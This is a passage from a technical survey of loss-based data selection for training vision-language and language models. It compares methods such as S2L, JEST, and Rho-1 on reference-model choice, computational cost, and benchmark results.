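Scoring with the small model takes little computation, because a model with 70 million parameters needs about a hundredth of the operations of one with 7 billion. If the researchers recorded losses every 500 updates over three epochs, with a separate pass over the data each time, recording took more computation than training the small model. Together, the two would still take only 2% or 3% of the computation of an ordinary training run of the large model. The ablations suggest that the total could be lower, since shorter curves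 worked nearly as well and training the small model on 100,000 examples was enough.

The comparison also included a kind of learnability score that ranks examples by how much fine-tuning lowers their loss. With Phi-2 and 50,000 examples, this method reached 48.7%, clearly below random selection. S2L also did well outside mathematics. With half of a set of 61,500 radiology reports, it matched or beat the full dataset on three measures of summary quality, while a random half did worse on all three.

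An independent test was less favourable to S2L. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, used it as a baseline for their own method. They fine-tuned three language models on about a third of 1.03 million instruction-response pairs and averaged each score over several benchmarks.

| Learner | Scoring model | S2L | Random response to each instruction | All the pairs |
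|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-1B | 31.7 | 32.8 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 44.7 | 46.1 | 44.8 |
| Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B | 29.6 | 28.1 | 29.9 |

S2L beat random selection only when the same model was used for scoring and training. The small models' loss curves may have been a poor guide, but three comparisons are too few to tell. The random baseline also had an advantage because it used every instruction once, while S2L could pick several responses to one instruction and none to another.

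### Do loss curves carry over?

S2L relies on examples that behave alike on the small model also behaving alike on the large one. The S2L paper cites *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022), which tracked the perplexity of individual tokens in held-out text as six OPT language models, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, trained on the same training data.

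Xia and colleagues found that tokens whose perplexity had levelled off in a 1.3-billion-parameter model after 10% of training had levelled off in larger models too, but many tokens that had levelled off in the largest model were still improving in smaller ones. For some tokens, perplexity rose in the 1.3-billion-parameter model but rose and then fell in larger models. When they plotted the curves against overall perplexity instead of the amount of training, the curves of different models largely overlapped, so a small model's curve looks like the early part of a large model's. However, about 40% of tokens fitted none of their categories, and the study covered pretraining, not fine-tuning.

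The direct evidence for *SmallToLarge (S2L)* is a set of plots in which examples clustered by their loss curves on Pythia-70M also moved together on Pythia-2.8B, although the shape of the curves could differ between the two models. This difference contradicts the proof's assumption that the two models' curves are close, but the method only needs the grouping to hold. *Data Selection for Fine-tuning Vision Language Models via Cross Modal Alignment Trajectories* (2025) reports closer agreement between 2- and 7-billion-parameter vision-language models, with an average distance between the two models' curves below 0.25 for most clusters. These curves track how the model aligns image and text, not the loss, and the distance is hard to judge without knowing how far apart the curves of unrelated examples are.

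Nagaraj and colleagues tested transfer between image classifiers with CLD, a method that keeps the training examples whose loss rises and falls with the loss on held-out images. They scored ImageNet with a ResNet-18, then trained a ResNet-34, a ResNet-50, a VGG-19 and a DenseNet-121 on the chosen images. They also trained each of these networks on images chosen from its own loss curves. The two accuracies differed by less than one point for every network and subset size, even for the two networks that aren't ResNets.

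CLD also adds little computation to training the small network. Training already produces the losses on the training images, and computing them for the held-out images, 1% of the data, adds about a third of a percent. Loss curves from the first 30 or 45 epochs gave nearly the same accuracy as curves from all 90, so the scoring run can be much shorter. The choice of held-out images matters more. When Nagaraj and colleagues filled a held-out set for CIFAR-100 with atypical images, which networks tend to memorise, accuracy fell at every subset size.

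### Where small models mislead

To test how small the scoring model can be, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained language models of several sizes on ten collections of text and compared their losses on six tests. The collections that gave lower losses in models with 57 million parameters generally also did so in models with 760 million, which took 175 times as much computation to train. On some tests this held even where the small models' answers were no better than guessing. With 370 times less computation than the large models, the agreement remained strong on four tests but weakened on two that involve answering factual questions.

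Choosing individual examples seems to require a closer match between the scoring model and the learner. Khaddaj and colleagues also used small models to estimate how much each training example helps on a target task, and used those estimates to pick data for the 760-million-parameter model. The data picked with every scoring model gave much better results than random data, but the benefit began to shrink once the scoring model used only about a quarter of the learner's computation.

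The small model's training settings can also change the answer. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 ways of assembling a pretraining dataset. With a 125-million-parameter model, a slight increase in the learning rate reversed the order of two versions of the same web collection that differed in how strict their deduplication was. Cutting the learning rate by a factor of 30 or more gave the small model's ranking of all 23 datasets a rank correlation above 0.95 with that of a one-billion-parameter model tuned separately for each dataset. This is probably because a tiny update changes the held-out loss almost entirely through the agreement between the training and held-out gradients, while larger steps bring in the curvature of the loss, whose effect depends on the learning rate. The result is for whole datasets, and nobody seems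 to have tested the same remedy on loss curves for single examples.

Even a well-trained small model may be unable to learn what a large one can. In *BLADE*, Wang and colleagues used a model with 1.1 billion parameters to choose the tokens on which Llama-2-7B would train. Average accuracy was 37.2, compared with 32.3 for random tokens, 33.8 for all tokens and 43.8 for tokens chosen using the large model's own losses. Relative to training on all tokens, the small model's choices improved accuracy about a third as much as the large model's did. The researchers suggest that the small model treats some difficult but learnable tokens as noise.

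A scoring model's family can matter as well as its size. *SPICE* (2026), which presents a method for choosing fine-tuning data, reports that small scoring models worked well for learners with 70 billion parameters. When the researchers trained only a small set of added parameters, using a tenth of the data matched or beat using the full dataset. But Qwen2-7B did worse with data selected using Llama-2-7B, a model of the same size from another family, than with data selected using Qwen2-7B itself.

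## What does the reference model's own training data decide?

A reference model's training data affects which examples score highly, as do its size and family. A model usually has a low loss on examples that resemble its training data, and because the learnability score subtracts that loss, those examples score high. Choosing the reference model's training data therefore amounts to choosing a target distribution, the mixture of data that the learner should end up training on.

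### Why familiar data scores high

Suppose a pool of captioned photographs contains a studio shot of a handbag and a snapshot of a street market. Both captions are accurate, and the learner's loss on each example is 2.0. A reference model trained on shopping catalogues might have a loss of 0.5 on the handbag and 1.8 on the market, which gives scores of 1.5 and 0.2. A reference model trained on travel photographs could easily reverse the order, even though the learner and the pool are the same.

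A simple case allows an exact calculation. Because the loss is a negative logarithm, e^score equals the reference model's probability divided by the learner's. ClassAct draws candidates in proportion to e^score, and therefore in proportion to this ratio. Suppose both models are language models that assign a probability to a whole document. Medical text makes up 1% of the pool and 50% of the reference model's training data, and each model has learnt its own mixture exactly, the learner's being that of the pool. Then:

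weight of a medical document = 0.50 / 0.01 = 50

weight of any other document = 0.50 / 0.99 ≈ 0.5

The pool holds 99 other documents for every medical one, but a medical document is about 99 times as likely to be drawn as any other. Half of the selected text is therefore medical, the same share as in the reference model's training data.

The learner then trains on this selection and gives medical text a higher probability, which lowers the ratio. In this example the mixture settles at about 9% medical text, between the shares in the pool and the reference data. Multiplying the scores by a large constant before drawing, or keeping only the top-scoring examples, moves the share closer to 50%. Real models don't learn mixtures exactly, but the calculation shows which way the score shifts the mixture.

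### A clean reference model for a noisy pool

Evans and colleagues tested the effect of the reference data with ActiveCLIP, a version of ClassAct for models that match images to captions. They trained one ViT-B reference model on ALIGN, a noisy collection of 1.6 billion image-caption pairs, and another on LTIP, which is smaller and more carefully curated. They then used each model to select half of the candidate pairs for training new ViT-B learners. The table gives the share of learner updates saved, relative to training on random pairs from the same pool. In the "zero-shot" ImageNet test, the model classifies images from the class names alone. The COCO test uses a set of captioned photographs, and the model has to find the right caption for an image.

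| Learner's pool | Reference model's data | Updates saved, ImageNet | Updates saved, COCO | Final ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIGN | ALIGN | 23% | 29% | 47.8 |
| ALIGN | LTIP | 48% | 48% | 53.2 |
| LTIP | ALIGN | 0% | 19% | 46.5 |
| LTIP | LTIP | 16% | 22% | 47.2 |

For a learner training on ALIGN, the reference model trained on LTIP saved about twice as many updates on ImageNet as the one trained on ALIGN itself. On the COCO task of finding the image for a caption, both saved 27%, but the LTIP reference model still led to a higher final accuracy.

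The best learner trained on the noisy pool, ALIGN, with a reference model trained on clean captions. It reached 53.2% on ImageNet, compared with about 46.6% for a learner trained on random LTIP pairs. ALIGN evidently contains many useful pairs, which random sampling mixes with bad ones, and a reference model trained on clean captions can help select them.

These figures include only the learner's updates. Both scoring models were as large as the learner, so by the break-even formula the total computation more than doubled.

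The pattern also held on WebLI, a larger web collection. Evans and colleagues trained reference models on 4 billion raw pairs and on curated subsets of 1 billion and 350 million, then used each model to select data from all three sets. The model trained on the smallest subset selected best in all but one case.

### Scoring a whole batch

*Data curation via joint example selection further accelerates multimodal learning* (Evans, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2024) introduces JEST, a method that centres on a reference model trained on curated data. JEST also scores batches of examples jointly instead of scoring each example separately.

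An image-caption model has two networks, one for images and one for captions, and each turns its input into a list of numbers, an embedding. The loss is low when an image's embedding is close to that of its own caption and far from those of the other captions in the batch. How hard a pair is therefore depends on the rest of the batch. A photograph captioned "a brown dog" is easy to match among cars and mountains, and much harder among fifty other dogs. JEST scores whole batches for this reason:

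batch score = learner's loss on the batch − reference model's loss on the same batch

The loss is a sum over all combinations of an image and a caption, so the batch score is too. Comparing every possible batch is out of the question, so JEST builds one in chunks:

1. Draw 163,840 candidate pairs at random, and compute or look up both models' embeddings.
2. Score each pair alone, using only the match between its image and its own caption. Draw 2,048 pairs, with higher scores more likely.
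3. Rescore the remaining candidates, now adding the terms that combine each of them with the pairs already drawn.
4. Draw another 2,048, and repeat until the batch has 16 chunks, or 32,768 pairs.
5. Update the learner on that batch.

Suppose two photographs show different breeds of terrier, and each image-caption pair scores 0.3 alone. The reference model can tell the breeds apart but the learner confuses them, so combining each image with the other's caption adds 0.8. Once the first pair is in the batch, the second pair's score rises to 1.1, an increase that scoring each pair alone would miss.

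With 16 chunks, the batches scored about as high as those from a brute-force search that took thousands of steps. Evans and colleagues then trained models on 3 billion pairs, using a reference model trained on about 100 million strictly filtered pairs. JEST needed 2 billion pairs to match the final performance of random batches when it discarded half of the candidates, 1 billion when it discarded 80%, and 0.67 billion when it discarded 90%. When the same reference model scored pairs independently, stricter filtering brought no such improvement.

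### From 133% extra computation to 10%

Let F be the compute for one forward pass of the learner on one pair. An ordinary update takes about 3F per pair. When JEST discards 80% of the candidates, the learner runs a forward pass on five pairs for each one it trains on, and reuses the forward pass for the pair it keeps. The five forward passes take 5F and the backward pass takes 2F, for a total of 7F, or 133% more than an ordinary update.

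This assumes that the reference model's outputs are already stored. If they aren't, computing them takes five more forward passes, which brings the total to 12F, four times the compute of an ordinary update. Storing the outputs takes more space than storing losses, because JEST's score depends on the batch and has to be computed from the embeddings. At 768 four-byte numbers each for the image and the caption, a billion pairs take about 6 terabytes.

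Flexi-JEST reduces the overhead by scoring at low resolution. It cuts each image into patches of 32×32 pixels instead of 16×16, so a forward pass takes about 28% as many operations. The learner trains on half of each batch at this resolution, because otherwise its low-resolution scores would be unreliable. The total is about 3.3F, or 10% more than an ordinary update.

The overhead is only 10% partly because training at mixed resolution saves computation. A mixed-resolution update takes 64% of the operations of an ordinary one, and scoring adds another 47%. Compared with random batches at the same mixture of resolutions, the overhead is about 73%. Those random batches are a stronger baseline than ordinary training, but Flexi-JEST still outperformed them with the same amount of computation for the learner's updates, as long as at least a quarter of the training data was at low resolution.

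### Matching SigLIP with a tenth of the examples

The main comparison is with SigLIP, an earlier Google model of the same kind trained on 40 billion randomly drawn examples. The table gives the average difference in accuracy over two ImageNet tests and two COCO tests. "JEST++" and "Flexi-JEST++" use a reference model trained on a larger curated set of about 600 million pairs.

| Run | Examples | Accuracy relative to SigLIP (points) | Reported computation (SigLIP = 100) |
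|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 40 billion | 0 | 100 |
| JEST | 5 billion | −0.5 | 29 |
| JEST++ | 4 billion | +2.8 | 23 |
| Flexi-JEST++ | 4 billion | +0.9 | 11 |
| JEST++, longer run | 10 billion | +4.0 | 58 |

Selecting examples with a reference model trained on 100 million pairs nearly matched SigLIP with an eighth of the examples. Using a reference model trained on the larger curated set matched it with a tenth.

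The reported computation leaves out training the reference model, which saw 5 billion examples, compared with 4 billion for the learners. If each of those 5 billion examples took as much computation as in the SigLIP run, the total rises from 23 to about 36 for JEST++ and from 11 to about 24 for Flexi-JEST++. The largest reduction in computation is then about fourfold instead of ninefold, unless several learners share the reference model.

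The tenfold saving in examples also makes the gain in accuracy seem larger than it is, because training on random examples improves accuracy very slowly at this scale. With 4 billion examples, JEST++ reached 76.9% on ImageNet. The same kind of model trained on 4 billion random examples reached 73.6%, only three points below the 40-billion run. The gap was wider on COCO, where JEST++ averaged 61.8% and random training averaged 52.5%.

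A filter had already removed WebLI pairs whose captions didn't match their images, but the reference model made it redundant. When Evans and colleagues took the filter away, ImageNet accuracy fell to 69.4% with training on random examples and only to 76.7% with JEST++.

### Weaker models, better selectors

Evans and colleagues found that a less accurate reference model can select better training examples than a more accurate one. They trained reference models for ten epochs each on four subsets of WebLI: a weakly filtered one with about a billion pairs, two moderately filtered ones with about 300 million each, and a strictly filtered one with about 100 million. Stricter filters gave less accurate models, since there was less data to learn from. But when the model trained on the strictly filtered subset selected the examples, the learner gained 2.7 points over random batches, compared with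 1.5 for moderate filtering and 0.3 for weak filtering.

The reference model's accuracy still matters, though. With the strict subset held fixed, training the reference model for longer raised both its own accuracy and the learner's, until both levelled off at about a billion examples. Enlarging the curated set to 600 million pairs raised both again. The reference data determines what kind of example the selector picks, and further training makes it better at identifying those examples. Comparing reference models that differ in both data and training length confounds the two effects.

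Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023), in *Data Filtering Networks*, had found the same split in offline filtering, where a small image-caption model keeps the pairs whose image and caption match best. They trained filter models on 10 million pairs, starting with a clean set and replacing more and more of it with unfiltered web data. The filter models' own ImageNet accuracy declined gradually, but as soon as a small part of their training data was unfiltered, the datasets they chose were only slightly better than no filtering. This is probably because a model trained on bad captions no longer scores them as poor matches.

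Fang and colleagues also showed that a filter model's training data affects the model trained on the pairs it selects. They fine-tuned one filter on ImageNet, COCO and the captioned image set Flickr30k, then trained a ViT-B/16 on its selections. The ViT-B/16 reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 72.9% when the filter was not fine-tuned, but its average over 38 tasks was slightly lower, at 60.9% instead of 61.2%.

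Some evidence suggests that the reference data isn't purely a target for the selected examples to resemble. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) studied the classifiers that many developers use to filter web text by its resemblance to a high-quality sample. These filters improve benchmark results, but the paper finds that much of the improvement comes from removing bad text, which almost any sensible target would exclude, and not from the filtered text being closer to the sample. The ActiveCLIP results fit a mixture of removing noise and matching a target. A reference model trained on the noisy pool saved 23% of the updates, and the clean data added the rest of the savings.

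### What a narrow reference set leaves out

The reference model used for JEST++ was a specialist. The table compares its accuracy (%) with that of SigLIP and of the learner it helped train.

| Test | SigLIP, 40 billion | Reference model, 5 billion | JEST++ learner, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, zero-shot | 76.7 | 67.1 | 76.9 |
| COCO, caption for an image | 65.2 | 74.2 | 70.3 |
| COCO, image for a caption | 47.4 | 56.8 | 53.3 |
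| Birds | 75.5 | 65.4 | 80.4 |
| Caltech (everyday objects) | 92.8 | 89.9 | 91.6 |
| Cars | 92.0 | 64.1 | 89.5 |
| Pets | 91.2 | 83.0 | 93.1 |

The learner's clearest gains over SigLIP included both COCO tests, where the reference model was strongest. It fell furthest behind SigLIP on cars, where the reference model was weakest. But it beat SigLIP by five points on birds, even though the reference model was ten points behind there. The learner still trains on the broad pool, and its own loss is half of the score.

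In *Active Data Curation Effectively Distills Large-Scale Multimodal Models*, Udandarao, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2024) used JEST's selection with larger reference models to train small models, and compared it with distillation, in which the small model learns to copy a larger one's outputs. Selection was better on most of the 27 tests, by more than five points on caption retrieval, but worse on four, including textures and, again, cars. They suggest that selection had filtered out the data those tests need. Combining selection with distillation from a second model, trained on the uncurated WebLI, gave better results than either method alone.

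Losses of this kind are easy to miss when the benchmarks resemble the curated data. *No Filter* (2024) compared image-caption models trained on English-only web data with models trained on data from the whole world. The English-only models did better on ImageNet and COCO but clearly worse on four tests that cover landmarks, household objects and cultures around the world. The gap was larger for photographs from poorer homes. JEST drew its pool from English pairs and reports its main results on ImageNet and COCO, so those results can't reveal a loss like this.

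A narrow selection may also stop helping as training gets longer. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) found that training only on filtered pairs was best for short runs, but a mixture of filtered and unfiltered pairs was best overall. In text, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared several public filters with the raw web pool. The raw pool gave the worst loss at small compute budgets and the best at the largest, which combined a billion-parameter model with a long run. A billion parameters is still small, and those filters don't adapt to the learner as JEST does. But the long JEST++ run in the table above stopped at 10 billion examples, so it doesn't show what happens at 40 billion.

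### The human work behind the reference data

Operation counts don't include the work of curating a dataset. Fang and colleagues trained their best filter on 357 million pairs with captions that people had verified. They put the computation for training the filter at less than a fiftieth of that for the model it served, which is correct but leaves out most of the work. If each caption took five seconds to check, a modest figure invented for illustration, checking all 357 million would take about 500,000 hours.

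Curation doesn't always need that much checking. Fang and colleagues also trained a filter on about 30 million captioned images from three publicly available sources, and it did at least as well as OpenAI's CLIP model in the same role. The larger JEST set instead used automatic filters for the text, the image and the match between them. About 600 million pairs couldn't meet the original standard, so a captioning model wrote new captions for the images that fell short. The reported computation also leaves out this captioning.

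Whoever chooses the reference data also decides what counts as a good example. JEST's filters favor attractive images and well-written captions, which suits a test like COCO. A hospital training a model for X-rays would need a different reference set and might have to build it by hand. Evans and colleagues call this dependence the main limitation of JEST, and suggest that future methods could infer the reference data from a model's intended tasks. Fan and Jaggi's experiments with DAiSy show how much the choice of data matters, since the same method helped with one target set and did nothing with another. Rho-1, a method for choosing single tokens of text, also trains its reference model on curated data.

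### Changing only the warm-up data

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Target Select for Itself*, measured how much the selected examples change when only the reference data changes. They tested LESS, the gradient-based method from Yin and Rush's comparison. LESS computes gradients at reference checkpoints from a warm-up run on part of the candidate pool, rather than subtracting a reference model's loss.

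Yang and colleagues ran six warm-ups on different subsets, keeping the pool, target examples and scoring rule the same. They then compared the 500 highest-ranked candidates for each pair of warm-ups. The least similar pair shared 35 candidates (7%) and the most similar shared 337 (67%), with a median of 212. They conclude that the warm-up data implicitly favors some candidates over others.

The effect on the finished models is less certain. The six selections led to F1 scores between 57.35 and 62.57 on TyDiQA, a question-answering test. But repeated runs of LESS on this test with different random seeds had standard deviations between 0.5 and 2.6 points. With a standard deviation of 2 points, six runs would typically span about five points by chance. So although the lists clearly changed, the quality of the data on them may not have changed much.

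Yang and colleagues' own method, TACS, briefly fine-tunes the model on the target examples rather than on the pool. It then ranks each candidate in the pool by how far its loss falls during this training, as a fraction of its starting loss. This is close to a learnability score, with an early checkpoint in place of the learner and a later one in place of the reference model. Averaged over four pools, TACS reached 60.9 on TyDiQA, compared with 59.7 for LESS and 48.1 for random selection. On two other benchmarks it was within half a point of random. Using the target examples directly also makes the choice of target explicit, and Yang and colleagues warn that any social bias in those examples can carry over to the selected data.

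### Selection in later vision-language systems

Google used this kind of selection for part of a released family of image-caption models. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) describes the family, which comes in four sizes. All the models trained on 40 billion examples without learnability selection. Only the two smallest versions, ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32, then trained on another 4 billion examples with the method of Udandarao and colleagues, keeping half of the candidates for ViT-B/16 and a quarter for ViT-B/32.

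Selecting data with a reference model makes sense for the small models. Udandarao and colleagues found that the best reference model was larger than the learner, up to a point: a ViT-B for a ViT-Ti learner and a ViT-L for a ViT-S. Someone who has just trained a family of models already has larger models to use as references for the small ones, but none for the largest.

The SigLIP 2 reference model also combined broad and narrow data. Tschannen and colleagues took a 400-million-parameter model from the same family, trained on the full multilingual mixture, and fine-tuned it on a billion examples from JEST's curated set. They report that this gave the benefit of adding a second, broader model without the computation for distillation. SigLIP 2's training differed from SigLIP's in several ways, so its improvement over SigLIP doesn't isolate the effect of selection.

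Three of the JEST researchers, Evans, Parthasarathy and Hénaff, also co-wrote *SigLIP 2*, yet its main runs used 40 billion examples without JEST. The larger models have done well without it. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranks image encoders by how well language models perform with them, and SigLIP 2 encoders from the three larger sizes hold the first nine places. The small ones would probably rank lower whatever data they trained on. *TuringViT* (2026), a more recent image encoder, curates its data before training. Its pipeline writes several new captions for each image, scores them and filters out the weak ones, without using the learner's own loss.

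## Do these scores help when training language models?

A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, and the text supplies the correct answer. No annotator can get this label wrong, but some tokens, such as usernames or page numbers, are unpredictable anyway. A high loss can therefore mean that the model could still learn the token or that the token is unpredictable, much as in classification it can mean that an example is hard or mislabeled. Researchers have used loss-based scores to choose whole documents and single tokens for pretraining, and answers for fine-tuning.

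### Pruning a web corpus

*When Less is More* (Marion, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested three scores on 7.6 billion tokens of filtered web text, split into sequences of 2,048 tokens.

| Score | What it measures for one sequence | Reference models needed |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | e^(average loss per token) | one, with between 124 million and 52 billion parameters |
| EL2N | the length of the error vector, averaged over tokens | one or ten, with 124 million parameters each |
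| Memorization | the share of 32 tokens that the model reproduces exactly after reading the 32 before them | one that has trained on the whole corpus |

"When Less Is More" (Marion et al., 2023) ranked pretraining sequences by perplexity, EL2N and memorization. It kept between 10% and 70% of the sequences, taken from the bottom, middle or top of each ranking, and trained a new 124-million-parameter model on each selection. With perplexity, keeping the lowest-scoring sequences gave the worst results and keeping the middle gave the best. When a 52-billion-parameter model did the scoring, training on the middle half of the corpus improved perplexity on held-out web text by 0.97% over training on all of it. The improvement was 1.5% when the model being trained had 1.5 billion parameters. EL2N and memorization did about as well as random pruning, and neither beat the full corpus.

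These gains are small, and they took a lot of computation. Every 124-million-parameter learner trained for 8,000 steps regardless of dataset size, so pruning didn't shorten training. A learner given 30% of the corpus trained on that subset about 15 times over. If operations scale in proportion to parameters, one pass of the 52-billion-parameter model over the corpus takes about 32 times as much computation as training the small learner. The pass takes about 12 times as much as training the 1.5-billion-parameter learner, which processed about one corpus's worth of text. The ratio would be lower for a much larger learner, but Marion and colleagues didn't train one.

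A small reference model takes far less computation but chooses worse data. The best selection by the 52-billion-parameter model gave a perplexity 2.2% better than the best selection by a 124-million-parameter model. EL2N did poorly even though its ten reference models trained for 1,000 steps each, or 10,000 in total, compared with the learner's 8,000. Averaging the ten models' scores chose no better data than using the scores of a single model.

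Marion and colleagues also fine-tuned some of the models on six GLUE tasks. Pruning often helped, but on several tasks random pruning did too. According to the paper's text, memorization and perplexity gave the best results on four of the tasks, but in its table an EL2N subset is ahead on all six. Most of the differences are a few points or less, and on the smallest task the standard deviation was often five or six points, so these results aren't enough to rank the scores.

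### Rho-1 and single tokens

A document that is worth keeping can still contain many tokens that aren't worth training on. Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *RHO-1*, measured how common such tokens are. They continued training TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, and saved a checkpoint after every billion. They then computed the loss of about 320,000 held-out tokens at each checkpoint and sorted the tokens by trajectory:

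| Loss over the run | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Low throughout | 51% |
| Falling | 26% |
| Rising | 12% |
| High throughout | 11% |

Loss clearly fell on only about a quarter of the tokens during training. The loss on many of the others fluctuated, and when Lin and colleagues examined those tokens, many turned out to be noise.

Their method, Rho-1, applies the learnability score to each token:

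excess loss = learner's loss on the token − reference model's loss on the token

Suppose a page reads "so the answer is 12. Posted by user 88213". The learner might have a loss of 1.5 on "12" and the reference model 0.2, an excess of 1.3. Both models have a loss of around 9 on the user number and close to 0 on "by", so the excess is near zero in both cases. Rho-1 would train on "12" first.

The procedure for the mathematical models was:

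1. Collect 0.5 billion tokens of high-quality mathematical text, some written by GPT models and some curated by hand.
2. Train a copy of the base model on this text for three epochs. This is the reference model.
3. Run the reference model over the 15 billion tokens of web pages to get its loss on every token.
4. Continue training the base model on the web pages. In each batch of a million tokens, count only the loss on the tokens with the highest excess loss: the top 60% for TinyLlama and the top 70% for Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters.

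The learner still reads the other tokens, because it needs them as context, but it isn't trained to predict them.

The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on nine tests, mostly of mathematics, with a few worked examples in each prompt.

| Model | Before | After ordinary training on 15 billion tokens | After Rho-1 on the same text | Gain over ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 13.4 | 21.6 | 38.1 | 16.5 |
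| Mistral-7B | 52.0 | 55.8 | 66.2 | 10.4 |

These gains are far larger than those from pruning documents. Lin and colleagues also trained TinyLlama on 80 billion tokens of general text, code and mathematics, using a reference model trained on 1.9 billion tokens, mostly instructions and answers. The average gain was 6.8 points over 15 benchmarks, and more than 10 points in code and mathematics.

Leaving tokens out of the loss saves hardly any computation, since the forward pass covers the whole text and the backward pass nearly all of it. By the three-pass estimate, reading 15 billion tokens with the reference model adds a third to the computation of ordinary training, and training the reference model adds another tenth, or about 43% in all. But Rho-1 reached the accuracy of ordinary training 5 to 10 times sooner. If that means it read only a tenth to a fifth as much text, it matched ordinary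 training with about a quarter to two fifths of the computation, including the reference model. It would then clearly save computation overall, unlike most methods in this field.

### How much came from the curated text

The learnability score pulls the learner towards the reference model's data, which here closely resembled the tests. One source of that data was MetaMath, a collection of problems made by rewriting training questions from GSM8K and MATH, two of the nine tests. The gains were also uneven. TinyLlama's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, rose from 6.4% with ordinary training to 29.8% with Rho-1, but its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science and mathematics rose only from 23.0% to 24.7%.

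Rho-1's lead over ordinary training shrank after both kinds of model received the same fine-tuning on 69,000 worked solutions that use a calculator-like tool. The remaining lead was 6.2 points for TinyLlama and 2.7 for Mistral-7B, on a somewhat different set of tests. The ordinary models probably learned from the worked solutions some of what Rho-1 had already learned from the web pages that most resembled its reference data.

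Lin and colleagues also tried the method without curated text, using a reference model trained only on the mathematical web pages. The average over six tests rose from 21.5% to between 23.0% and 24.8%, depending on how tokens were scored. That is a gain of at most 3.3 points, compared with 16.5 points from the curated reference on the larger set of tests. The two gains aren't directly comparable, because these runs scored tokens by the reference model's loss or entropy alone and didn't subtract it from the learner's loss. Still, the results suggest that most of the gain comes from the curated text and a small part from removing noisy tokens.

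### Pretraining from scratch

In Rho-1's main experiments, the learner and the reference model start from the same base model. At the first step, their losses differ only because the reference model has trained for three epochs on curated text, so the excess loss measures how much that training helped with each token. Few starting points would make a learnability score more informative.

A model that starts from random parameters has no such advantage. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, its initial loss is about 10.8 on every token, so its excess loss is 10.8 minus the reference model's loss. Ranking by excess loss therefore puts the easiest tokens first, which is probably harmless for a short time but is unrelated to what the learner lacks. The reference model also has to be trained. In continued pretraining, this takes a short extra run from an existing model, but for a new model of the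 same size it can take as much computation as training the learner.

In *ESLM*, Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025) used Rho-1 as a baseline for their own method, training versions of GPT-2 from scratch on a 6-billion-token mixture of web text, books, code and other sources. Their reference models were the final checkpoints of ordinary GPT-2 runs of the same size. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over nine benchmarks.

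| Learner and data | Ordinary training | Rho-1 |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters, equal shares of each source | 38.5 | 38.5 |
| 124 million parameters, weighted shares | 39.6 | 39.1 |
| 350 million parameters, equal shares | 42.8 | 42.9 |

Rho-1 brought little or no gain and was much slower. The 124-million-parameter model took 17.9 hours to reach a fixed validation loss, compared with 5.3 hours for ordinary training. Bal and colleagues say selective methods are slow because they use the hardware poorly, but their GPUs were 88% busy with Rho-1 and 96% busy without it, which would explain a slowdown of only about a tenth. The reference model's forward passes would add perhaps a third, and the rest may come from slower code or extra steps.

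This test selected tokens without using curated text, so it doesn't contradict Lin and colleagues, whose own uncurated reference model gave only small gains. Bal and colleagues also had a competing method to promote, but their result agrees with that of Kaddour and colleagues, who found no benefit from RHO-LOSS when they pretrained BERT from scratch. Neither the main Rho-1 experiments nor the GPT-2 test combined a curated reference model with pretraining from scratch, so whether that combination helps remains an open question.

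In *BLADE*, Wang and colleagues criticise Rho-1 for its fixed reference model, which the learner can outperform. The learner has little time to do so in a 15-billion-token run, because the reference model started from the same point and trained on better text, but it has plenty of time if it starts from scratch and trains for trillions of tokens.

### Token selection in instruction tuning

Rho-1's score has since served as a baseline in instruction tuning, where a pretrained model learns from pairs of instructions and responses. *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* (2026) compares several ways of choosing the response tokens. For Llama-3.2-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, it reports these accuracies in percent:

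| Tokens trained on | Average of four general tests | MATH, the target task | Average of the two columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the pretrained model) | 45.5 | 0.6 | 23.1 |
| All | 40.8 | 16.7 | 28.7 |
| Random choice | 45.3 | 11.3 | 28.3 |
| Rho-1 | 44.9 | 14.7 | 29.8 |
| LLMLingua-2 | 45.1 | 15.0 | 30.0 |

Training on every token teaches the most mathematics but damages the model's general abilities. Leaving tokens out limits the damage, even when they are chosen at random. Rho-1 beat random choice by 1.5 points overall, with a standard deviation of about 0.35, so the advantage is probably real but small. LLMLingua-2, a tool designed to shorten prompts rather than choose training data, did as well as Rho-1. *ssToken* (2025), which proposes another selection method for fine-tuning, says reference-model methods improve substantially on training on everything, but that the field needs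 more practical versions.

### DavIR: loss reduction as a share

Most data selection methods for fine-tuning choose whole examples. *DavIR* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) first scored each example by how much lower its loss was under a reference model than under the base model. The reference model was a copy of the base model fine-tuned on the full dataset. These scores depended heavily on the length of the text. On Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with responses written by a language model, the rank correlation between score and length had an absolute value of 0.75 for Gemma-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters.

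Averaging the loss over tokens doesn't remove this dependence. The further a model gets into a text, the more context it has, so the later tokens of a long response are easier to predict and the average loss is lower. DavIR therefore divides by the starting loss:

score = (base model's loss − reference model's loss) / base model's loss

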